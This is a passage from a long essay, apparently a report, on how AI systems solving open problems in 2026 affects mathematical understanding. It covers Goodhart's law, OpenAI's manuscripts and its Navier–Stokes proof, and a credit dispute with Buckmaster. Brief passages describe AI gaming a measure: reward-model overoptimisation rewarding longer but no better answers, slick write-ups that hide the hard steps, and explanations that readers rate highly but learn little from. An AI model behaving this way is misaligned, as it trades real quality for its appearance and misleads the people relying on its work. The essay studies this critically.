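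In March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in full. He used certain complex numbers to split *x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ into *p* factors, just as *x*² + *y*² splits into (*x* + i*y*)(*x* − i*y*), where i is the square root of −1. If the factors have no common divisor and their product is a *p*th power, each factor ought to be essentially a *p*th power too, and Lamé thought this led to a contradiction. The step works for ordinary whole numbers because each of them breaks into primes in only one way. Joseph Liouville immediately asked whether the same was true of the numbers Lamé was using, and Ernst Kummer had already found that in general it is not.

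A simpler number system shows how unique factorisation can fail. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further within the system. Kummer dealt with such failures by supposing that the factors do break down, into "ideal numbers" outside the system. Three are enough here. If we call them P, Q and R, then 2 is P × P, 3 is Q × R, and the other two factors are P × Q and P × R. Both ways of writing 6 now give P × P × Q × R, so factorisation is unique again. Kummer used this idea to prove Fermat's claim for many prime exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Richard Dedekind later turned ideal numbers into "ideals", which students now meet in a first course on abstract algebra. Kummer developed his theory without fully solving Fermat's problem, and historians think he cared more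 about another question in number theory, the higher reciprocity laws.

The link to elliptic curves came more than a century later. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had suspected that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular". Roughly, this means that if one counts the curve's solutions using remainders after division by each prime, the counts match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function.

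In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey supposed that Fermat was wrong, so that *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ for some whole numbers, and considered the curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ). The right-hand side is zero when *x* is 0, *a*ᵖ or −*b*ᵖ. The gaps between these values are *a*ᵖ, *b*ᵖ and *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ, which equals *c*ᵖ, so the product of the gaps is a perfect *p*th power. This is so unusual that Frey doubted the curve could be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre identified the missing step in the argument, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in 1986. Fermat's Last Theorem was then known to follow from a conjecture that number theorists badly wanted to prove for other reasons.

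Andrew Wiles spent seven years on that conjecture, mostly in private. Each elliptic curve has a "representation", which describes how certain symmetries of algebraic numbers act on special points of the curve. The representation has a simplified version for each prime. Wiles showed that, under suitable conditions, if a simplified version comes from a modular form, then the full representation does too. Earlier work had already shown that the simplified version for the prime 3 comes from a modular form in most of the cases he needed, and he used the prime 5 to handle the rest. His theorem covered a large class of curves that includes Frey's, so Frey's curve would have to be modular. Ribet's theorem showed that it could not be, so the curve does not exist and Fermat's Last Theorem has no counterexample.

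A referee found a gap in the proof Wiles announced in 1993, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it in 1994. By 2001 Taylor and three colleagues had extended the method to every elliptic curve with rational coefficients, and number theorists have since used later versions of it to prove other conjectures. Modularity is one case of reciprocity in the Langlands program. At the start of November, Calegari judged that OpenAI's release of more than 700 papers had made hardly any progress on the general problem.

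Mathematicians gained much less from learning that Fermat was right. Few other results depended on it, and most number theorists already believed it. By 1993 computer calculations had confirmed it for every exponent up to four million. In 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss had declined to work on the problem, saying he could easily write down many such isolated statements that nobody could prove or refute. According to a Taipei Times (2026) article on AI and mathematics, people pursued it largely for the intellectual challenge. The article quotes the mathematician Benjamin Collas, who regards theorems and proofs as the "residue" of mathematical work. Collas (2026) considers human understanding to be its product, and Fermat's Last Theorem fits this view about as well as any theorem could.

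Fermat's Last Theorem is also a flattering example, because writers tell its story for how well it turned out. Hard problems settled by long, dull calculations attract fewer books. Collas's description fits the modularity theorem less well, since number theorists use its truth all the time. The solution of Fermat's Last Theorem was also a sign of only the last stage of the work, since Kummer's and Frey's ideas were available while the problem was still open.

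### Solutions that explained little

To prove the four-colour theorem, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries and showed that the map must contain at least one of them. A computer took over a thousand hours to check that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that if four colours are enough for every smaller map, they are also enough for any map that contains the arrangement. The smallest map that needs five colours would therefore need only four, which is a contradiction.

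A reader can follow all of this and still have no idea what is special about four. Later work made the proof more certain but did not explain this. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier checked a version of the proof with the proof assistant Coq. The proof did contain human ideas, however. Its strategy went back to Alfred Kempe, whose mistaken proof of 1879 was accepted for eleven years, and to Heinrich Heesch. Graph theorists still use the technique behind the list. By the declaration's own wording, the proof is half an exception, because its methods are interesting but it gives little insight into the result.

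In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to find out whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes and gives no insight into why the limit falls there. The result shows that mathematicians could settle an open problem without much insight years before language models were useful for research. But few people outside the field had heard of the problem, so the result hardly counts against a claim about famous ones.

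The classification of finite simple groups weakened the connection between proof and understanding in another way. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Around a hundred authors proved it, in several hundred papers totalling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. Mathematicians had treated the proof as finished for some twenty years when it was not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a solution guaranteed understanding of the complete argument.

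Just knowing that the classification is true was also very useful, unlike knowing that Fermat's theorem is true. To prove something about all finite groups, mathematicians can often reduce the question to simple groups and work through the list, without having read the proof. László Babai used the classification this way in 2015 to find a much faster method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

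### Understanding without a famous solution

Solutions were much less useful for identifying who lacked understanding. Tao calls theory building "a complementary activity of at least equal significance" to problem solving, and in the Quanta interview he gave several examples. René Descartes's coordinates let people treat a circle as the equation *x*² + *y*² = 1, and so use algebra to solve problems in geometry, and vice versa. In the twentieth century algebraists realised that whole numbers, polynomials and many other objects are all examples of one structure, called a ring. These ideas are valuable mainly because they let people think about thousands of questions at once, and that value can't be measured by any single famous problem.

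Mathematicians can understand why a statement should be true and still be nowhere near a solution. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. As the Planet Musings essay explains, the conjecture is overwhelmingly likely if one models the primes as scattered at random with the right density, and the model agrees closely with computer data. Many mathematicians have understood this for about a century, but it would be of limited help in finding a proof, which mainly requires techniques strong enough to make the heuristic rigorous. A solution is therefore chiefly a sign of a new technique. Insight into why the result holds may come with the technique or may predate it by decades.

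The reward system reflected this bias. Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians created value by introducing new concepts but made their living from theorems. This slightly oversimplifies, since Alexander Grothendieck won a Fields Medal in 1966 largely for rebuilding the foundations of algebraic geometry. But outsiders often couldn't see what a theory was worth until somebody else used it to prove a theorem. Pierre Deligne, one of the declaration's signatories, used Grothendieck's theory to prove the last of the Weil conjectures. Grothendieck was disappointed because he had hoped the proof would follow from a deeper theory he had planned. Half a century before AI companies entered the field, the two men disagreed about whether a solution had brought enough understanding.

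### Whether the sign was certain

The theory builders don't contradict the medallists, who say that solutions came with insight, not that insight always led to solutions. The four-colour theorem counts against them if "a certain sign" means an infallible one. The phrase could also mean only a sign of some kind, which nobody would dispute. The history supports a claim between these readings fairly well, namely that while only people could find hard proofs, solving a famous problem nearly always produced methods that other mathematicians could use, and usually some insight into the result as well. "Nearly always" is a judgement from well-known cases, because nobody seems to have taken a list of famous problems and counted. The medallists' argument needs only this claim, because a sign that is usually right is still useful and can still be lost.

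The exceptions also support the explanation from scarcity. In the four-colour theorem, Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and the colouring of the whole numbers, a computer did the part of the work that no person could have done by hand. If solutions used to indicate understanding because people could not solve hard problems without it, the connection should fail first in cases like these. The classification of finite simple groups fits this pattern less well, because mathematicians wrote nearly all of it without computers and produced more proof than any of them could read.

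## How optimising a measure separates it from its goal

On 9 October 2026, Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech on the past, present and possible future of mathematics. In *Math 2.0* (2026), the blog post that accompanied his slides, he attributed the field's present condition to an "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI". He had already applied Goodhart's law in his August essay to explain how such an emphasis could be excessive. The goals of mathematics, including solving problems and understanding them, used to advance together, but they can separate when people push too hard on one or two of them. More solutions therefore need not bring more understanding.

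### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, in a paper on UK monetary policy. In his original wording, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with the quantity of money, and tries to control spending by controlling that quantity. Banks and their customers look for ways around the controls, and the old relationship stops holding.

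Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised this version in a 1997 article on audits of British universities, though Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the reformulation a year earlier. Strathern's subject was close to the medallists', because auditors need something they can count, and Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes theorems, proofs and refutations as "the countable part of mathematics".

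Both versions of the law describe a loss of information, because people can no longer infer what they used to from Goodhart's regularity or Strathern's measure. Neither version states that the underlying goal suffers, which is what the medallists fear when they write that the tool may turn against the goal. Goodhart's law can support part of that conclusion, but the rest needs further support.

### Why AI makes the law bite

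Mathematicians had made solutions a target long before AI companies took an interest. In Ultracold's *World's best mathematicians discuss AI with me*, the science journalist who interviewed Tao in July 2026 reports his view that a culture of chasing prestige had left mathematics vulnerable to a crisis. But solutions remained a fairly good measure of understanding, because ambition gave people a reason to solve hard problems but no way to solve them without new ideas. A measure fails in the way Goodhart described only when people have both a motive to raise it and a way to do so without advancing the goal it stands for.

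Tao gives one technical and one economic reason why AI is particularly likely to trigger the law. The technical reason is that generative AI is "ungrounded". It optimises for output that looks satisfactory, but people want the quality which that appearance is supposed to indicate, so AI is unusually good at producing output that has the appearance without the quality. His best illustration is how AI systems write up proofs. He finds that their spelling, grammar and formatting are nearly flawless, but that the write-ups often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to new ones, or even obscure the new ones.

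This technical reason has less force when experts check the substance of the output than when nobody does. Tao cites First Proof, an independent project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. For its second batch of ten problems, expert referees judged the answers of four systems for correctness and exposition. On seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. By contrast, dozens of AI-generated proofs have accumulated on a website devoted to the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and many have not been checked by experts. Tao thinks many of the proofs are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for the proof, and several people who submitted one have said they are not qualified to do so.

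The economic reason is that the AI industry makes money from achievements it can demonstrate, quote and benchmark, and these are largely the ones mathematicians have used as proxies for understanding. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story that the companies are essentially claiming to have solved "the intellectually hardest thing ever", and so to be able to solve everything. Tao complained in a blog comment two days before the declaration, quoted by Howlett, that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

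Tao treats the two reasons as independent, and the medallists' argument depends mostly on the economic one. Even if every machine-made proof were correct and beautifully written, a company that wanted publicity would get most of it on the day it announced the solution, and would gain much less from the years of talks and simplifications that used to follow.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms that people had been discussing under Goodhart's name: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both briefly define them.

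Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Similarly, a hiring committee that picks the candidate who has solved the most problems will usually get somebody good, but will also tend to get somebody who was lucky in their choice of problems.

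In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which people observed its correlation with the goal. Mathematicians learned how solutions relate to insight from careers in which a person solved perhaps a handful of important problems, so their experience is a poor guide to OpenAI's release of more than 700 papers.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with the length of a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. A model that optimises for this grader then writes longer answers that are no better. In mathematics, the solution usually came from a new idea. If a machine reaches the solution by another route, nobody needs to have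 had the idea. In *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, Green reports Tao's worry that AI can give answers "without any understanding of where the answers come from".

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the measure on purpose, as a researcher does by presenting a machine's proof as their own work. Tao wants to avoid "at all costs" a situation in which authors use AI covertly because they fear their colleagues' criticism.

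Of the four mechanisms, the medallists worry mainly about the causal one. They do not accuse the companies of faking anything, and they would object to solutions without understanding even if there were only a few. The distinction matters because the mechanisms do very different amounts of damage.

### Why imperfect correlation is not enough

Regressional Goodhart alone leads to disappointment but does no harm, as a short calculation shows. Let *P* be a mathematician's record at solving problems and *U* the same person's understanding. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, so that *P* = 2 means two standard deviations above it. Suppose that the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows the familiar bell curve and that they are related along a straight line. Their correlation, *ρ*, is greater than 0 and less than 1. Then

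*U* = *ρP* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *Z*,

where *Z* covers everything that affects understanding and has nothing to do with the person's record. On average *Z* is zero, whatever the value of *P*. The expected understanding of somebody with a record of *p* is therefore

E[*U* | *P* = *p*] = *ρp*.

If *ρ* is 0.6, a person with a record of 2 has an expected understanding of 1.2, and a person with a record of 4 has an expected understanding of 2.4. A committee that took the records at face value would overestimate understanding by 0.8 on average in the first case and 1.6 in the second. But it would still do better to choose the person with the record of 4. A higher *p* means a higher expected *U* as long as *ρ* is positive, however small, and the relationship between *p* and *U* does not change.

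Strathern's sentence is nevertheless true in this model. Among the roughly 2.3 per cent of people whose records are above 2, the records are close together, but *Z* varies as much as it does among everybody else. The correlation between record and understanding within this group is therefore only about 0.25, so their records are little help in ranking them by understanding, although their average understanding is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove more generally that when the goal and the error in the measure are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter while the expected goal keeps rising, which they call "benign" Goodhart.

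Rare but enormous errors make optimising a measure more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a measure as the goal plus an error, and find that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Errors that follow a power law are extreme much more often. If extreme errors are also more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from large errors, and selecting more narrowly makes the result worse. For such errors, they suggest as a rough limit that when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The Fields Medal, awarded to at most four people every four years, is far more selective than that.

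Nobody has measured how far mathematicians' records of solved problems misrepresent their understanding, but AI could easily make extreme errors more common. Luck might once have given someone one or two more solutions than their understanding warranted, but a single well-funded run of an AI system can now produce hundreds. The longest lists of solutions would mainly show who had the most computing power.

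If the errors are unrelated to the goal, selecting on the measure cannot do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors follow a power law. A person who understands more is then at least as likely to reach any given score, so the people who reach it understand at least as much, on average, as everybody else. A high score can indicate poor understanding only if the errors are larger where understanding is smaller. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. A similar relationship could arise in mathematics, because the researchers who spend the least time trying to understand have the most time to collect solutions from a machine.

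### A signal lost without any loss of insight

Single solutions can also become a worse measure without any damage to the goal. An easy method makes a solution weaker evidence of a new idea, but it need not reduce the number of new ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematicians make 1,000 attempts on open problems and gain a new insight in 10 per cent of them. An attempt with an insight solves its problem half the time, and an attempt without one does so 0.5 per cent of the time. On average, that gives 50 solutions with an insight and 4.5 without.

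Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a particular solution came with an insight. If *r* is the success rate of attempts without one, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × *r*).

With *r* at 0.005, the chance is about 0.92. If AI raises *r* to 0.4, attempts without an insight yield 360 solutions, and the chance falls to about 0.12.

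The 1,000 attempts still produce 100 insights, and 50 of those still lead to solutions. Mathematicians understand as much as they did before, although a solution no longer reliably indicates understanding. They also have about 360 extra theorems, which almost anyone would consider a gain.

The declaration does not always distinguish clearly between losing a signal of understanding and losing understanding itself. To conclude from the lost signal that people understand less than they otherwise would, the medallists need a further premise about how easily obtained solutions change what people do.

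### Three ways to lose the goal

The most direct possibility is that researchers divert their effort. Suppose committees go on rewarding solutions after the signal has failed. Researchers respond by giving up half of their 1,000 attempts and, in place of each, running an AI system on ten problems without trying to follow its work. These quick runs succeed 40 per cent of the time and give nobody any insight. The table compares the three situations.

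| | Before AI | Cheap solutions, same effort | Cheap solutions, half the effort diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by mathematicians | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Quick machine runs | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| New insights | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Solutions | 54.5 | 410 | 2,205 |
| Chance that a solution came with an insight | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the number of insights has halved, while the number of solutions has risen more than fivefold. Before AI, halving the attempts would have halved the solutions too, so anyone counting solutions would have noticed the problem. When AI makes solutions easy to produce, someone using the same count would conclude that mathematics is healthier than ever. People who still trust this failed signal can contribute to the loss of insight, because they reward the behaviour that causes it and do not see the result.

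The invented numbers cannot show how far this is happening, but they do show what evidence to look for. The number of solutions will not reveal a diversion of effort, so somebody would have to find out how mathematicians spend their time and what they can explain.

AI may also use up the problems. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that AI is mining the supply of good, fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Problems might therefore lose their value to researchers even if nobody mistook a solution for understanding and every hiring committee stopped counting solutions.

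Fewer people may also learn to do mathematics at all, if beginners stop struggling with problems that a machine can solve at once. Gowers learned a good deal from his failed attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, and he only had to be unaware that part of the problem had been solved two centuries earlier. This loss would take the longest to appear, because today's experts could still understand whatever the machines produced.

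All three premises are plausible, but none follows from Goodhart's law, and there are also forces in the other direction. The example assumed that nobody learns anything from the quick machine runs. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas", well beyond calculations or arguments that a strong researcher would already know. If that is right, people can find insights in machine-made proofs. In the last column of the table, mathematicians would recover the 50 lost insights if they gained one from every 40 of the 2,000 quick-run solutions. Studying a single proof for insights sounds easy, but studying 2,000 sounds harder, and Sahai expects everyone in the profession to experience being unable to keep up.

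AI can also increase understanding directly. The day before the declaration appeared, Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, wrote that he had used AI to understand mathematical ideas better, which he considered the ostensible purpose of research. He would have been thrilled for things to stay as they were, but he worried that they couldn't because the new tools are upending the way people do mathematics. So for Baker, understanding had increased even as problem solving was failing as a sign of it, and his fears were about the future. His experience does not show what happens to people who start using the tools without a mathematician's training.

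### Real proofs and missing understanding

In many familiar cases of Goodhart's law, a higher score no longer reflects a real gain. When a school drills its pupils for an exam, for example, their marks improve although they know little more about the subject. A proof checked in Lean is different because it does establish that the theorem is true, so long as the formal statement matches the intended question. On 28 September, the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg wrote in *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) that she expected the results in OpenAI's collection of manuscripts to be true, since people can and will check the Lean versions. She thought it was still an open question whether the manuscripts contained any proofs that a person could read and gain understanding from.

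The gap that matters is therefore between proof and understanding, and Tao's essay shows how it arose. He begins with the simplest target, to solve as many open problems as possible, and points out that people who pursue it produce many wrong proofs. Any mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. He therefore adds that somebody must verify the solutions. AI and proof assistants are making verification much easier, but mathematicians can then end up with a correct proof that nobody understands, including the people who asked the machine for it. So he adds that mathematicians must be able to understand the results.

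Lean cannot check that last requirement, and people can over-optimise for it too. Tao describes proofs that are "too slickly written", in which routine steps and difficult ones look equally easy. A human author who found a step hard usually leaves some trace, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that shows readers where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the text may remove these traces along with the typing errors, making the proof easy to read but hard to learn from. A company could train its models to write explanations that readers rate highly but learn little from. Tao's improved targets are better than the original, but each could still be over-optimised in the same way.

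Since the proofs are real, whether Goodhart's law applies depends on what mathematics is for, because the law applies only when the goal is distinct from the measure. For the problem-solvers at one end of Gowers's spectrum, a solution is much of what they want, so faster solving brings them closer to their goal, even if they would rather have found the solution themselves. Only people who also want understanding, or want it more, can complain that the measure has separated from the goal. Applying Goodhart's law here therefore requires assuming something like the medallists' ranking of understanding above solutions, so the law cannot support that ranking.

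The analogy also fits the companies less well than it fits the mathematicians. According to the declaration that Tao published, AI companies use open problems as a benchmark for their models. A solution is still good evidence of what a model can do, which is what the companies want to learn and to show. A model that settles a question on which generations of experts failed is clearly very capable, whether or not anyone understands its proof. Solutions have failed as a measure for mathematicians, universities and funders, who took them as a sign that somebody had understood something. The companies caused that failure without making the mistake Goodhart described.

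Who could prevent the harm depends on its main cause. If the main danger is diverted effort, mathematicians can do a good deal to prevent it themselves, because they decide whom to hire and what to praise. If the main danger is that companies use up the best problems, better hiring would not stop them. Someone would have to persuade the companies to want something besides the solution.

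## What AI companies optimise for in mathematics

The medallists claim that AI companies pursue solutions as a benchmark for their models, and that these solutions now come without the understanding that used to accompany them. The evidence from 2026 supports the first claim almost entirely, but the second only in part, because many of the machine-made proofs contain ideas that mathematicians want to learn.

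### Why mathematics suits machine learning

AI companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning. Wei, an OpenAI researcher interviewed by Scientific American, describes this as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour until the good becomes more likely. This requires a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. In mathematics, a program can compare a number with the correct answer, and Lean can check a whole proof. Programs can even check answers to some unsolved problems. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has collected a set of these, with purpose-built programs to test any proposed solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their 668 places. A computer can check such a table in a moment, even though finding one may be extremely hard.

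Mathematics needs no physical experiments, so a company can often find out within a day whether a proof is correct. Testing a proposed drug takes years, because chemists have to make it and doctors have to try it on patients. Much of the mathematical literature is also online, so a model can learn from it in training and search it later. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could read a stored copy of the internet and run code, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Objectivity also appeals to companies that want to build superhuman intelligence, as Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* points out. They can show that a machine has done something no person could, and nobody can dismiss it as a matter of taste.

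None of this makes understanding easier to check. In the interview with Wei, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the tasks they associate with artificial general intelligence "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". Explaining a theorem so that others can use it is already such a task.

AI companies use mathematics to test and display their models' general ability, and do not build the models mainly to prove theorems. The medallists object to this use of mathematics when they call it a benchmark. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI emphasised that the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics.

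### The results of 2026

Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of problems with known answers. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Once a model solves nearly every problem on a test, the test cannot show whether the next model is better. Open problems can still show this, and models cannot have memorised the answers because nobody has written them down.

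On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra. One improved the upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Another established that "non-sofic" groups exist, which are groups that simpler ones cannot approximate in a particular way. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units of text it charges customers for. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, read this as $2,000 per problem, or $20,000 in all. Either sum is far less than a mathematician's annual salary. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

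OpenAI was more forthcoming about its failures in October. By 21 September, a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined them within days. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234 problems, and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent.

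OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost of a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100–$1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A company can accept failing on nine problems out of ten because each attempt costs so little, whereas a mathematician with that failure rate would have spent decades on the attempts.

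*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a wider count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Frequent mention is a fair measure of fame, so the recent solutions include the landmark problems the medallists had in mind, as well as questions that few people had tried.

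### How OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes problem shows in most detail how a company pursues a famous solution. Write **u** for the velocity of a fluid at each point, *p* for its pressure, *ν* for its viscosity, or internal friction, and **f** for any outside force. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, the equations are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ**u** + **f**,

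∇ · **u** = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. The second equation means the fluid is incompressible. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup.

Charles Fefferman's official version of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force. Under C and D, the motion does not stay smooth for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force. Each pair has one statement for unbounded space and one for space that repeats periodically. OpenAI proved C and D. In its solution, a fluid at rest forms a vortex that spirals inwards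 and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite.

A blowup is easy to find if any force is allowed. Anyone can write down a motion that reaches infinite speed, put it into the first equation and call whatever is left over **f**, but this force will normally become infinite or jagged too. It is much harder to choose a motion whose enormous terms cancel precisely enough to keep the remainder smooth.

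Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed much of the strategy without AI. They combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, in what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Tao describes each layer as a small, rapidly varying correction that the slower motion underneath amplifies exponentially, until the layer takes over at just the right time for the next one to do the same. By 2023 they had produced a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the combined force in their construction was too rough to meet the prize problem's standard.

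Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year extending this method with the help of AI models. In August 2026 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and Lean confirmed it. Buckmaster called the first proof the AI generated "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two began rewriting it so that others could follow it.

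OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set their newest internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Different groups tried to prove different statements, and the researchers passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

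The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, estimated the actual cost at several million dollars. OpenAI therefore spent more than the $1 million prize, which it does not intend to claim.

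The problem's difficulty explains much of the expense but not why OpenAI chose it. Five days before the announcement, Tao wrote that a solution would not radically change weather or climate modelling, since engineers and scientists already know how well their simulations work. OpenAI says it wanted to evaluate its model on the Millennium problems and "a few other high-impact problems", which is almost exactly the practice the medallists describe.

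### The dispute with Buckmaster

Late on 7 September, Buckmaster published the Euler result and a statement about OpenAI. He alleged that the company had turned to the version of the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force after hearing about his work. By his account, OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a Navier–Stokes paper that would acknowledge its model, and Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. When Buckmaster threatened to tell the press, he says, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He also asked whether OpenAI's model had access to his private prompts to Codex, the company's coding tool. Bubeck told him it had not but, according to Buckmaster, would not say whether the company trained the model on user data.

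OpenAI announced its result about twelve hours later and denied having seen any of the pair's unpublished work. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method but said the Euler proof used a completely different one. The company recognised that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been first to solve the forced Euler problem and said it had offered them a joint release.

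OpenAI also thought it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but conceded that it could not rule this out. In September, Live Science reported a narrower assurance from OpenAI that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That would cover the August breakthrough but not the months of work before it. The technology news site TNW cautions that the account of the private conversations comes from one participant and that OpenAI disputes it.

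Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of whether researchers can trust a company's tools with unpublished discoveries. The undisputed facts matter more to the medallists' argument. OpenAI says a rumour prompted it to set thousands of agents to work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been trying to make their proof readable, but released it early because a competitor had heard about their work. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers could "only be described as AI slop". Both groups had correct results, but the race between them left readers with a worse explanation.

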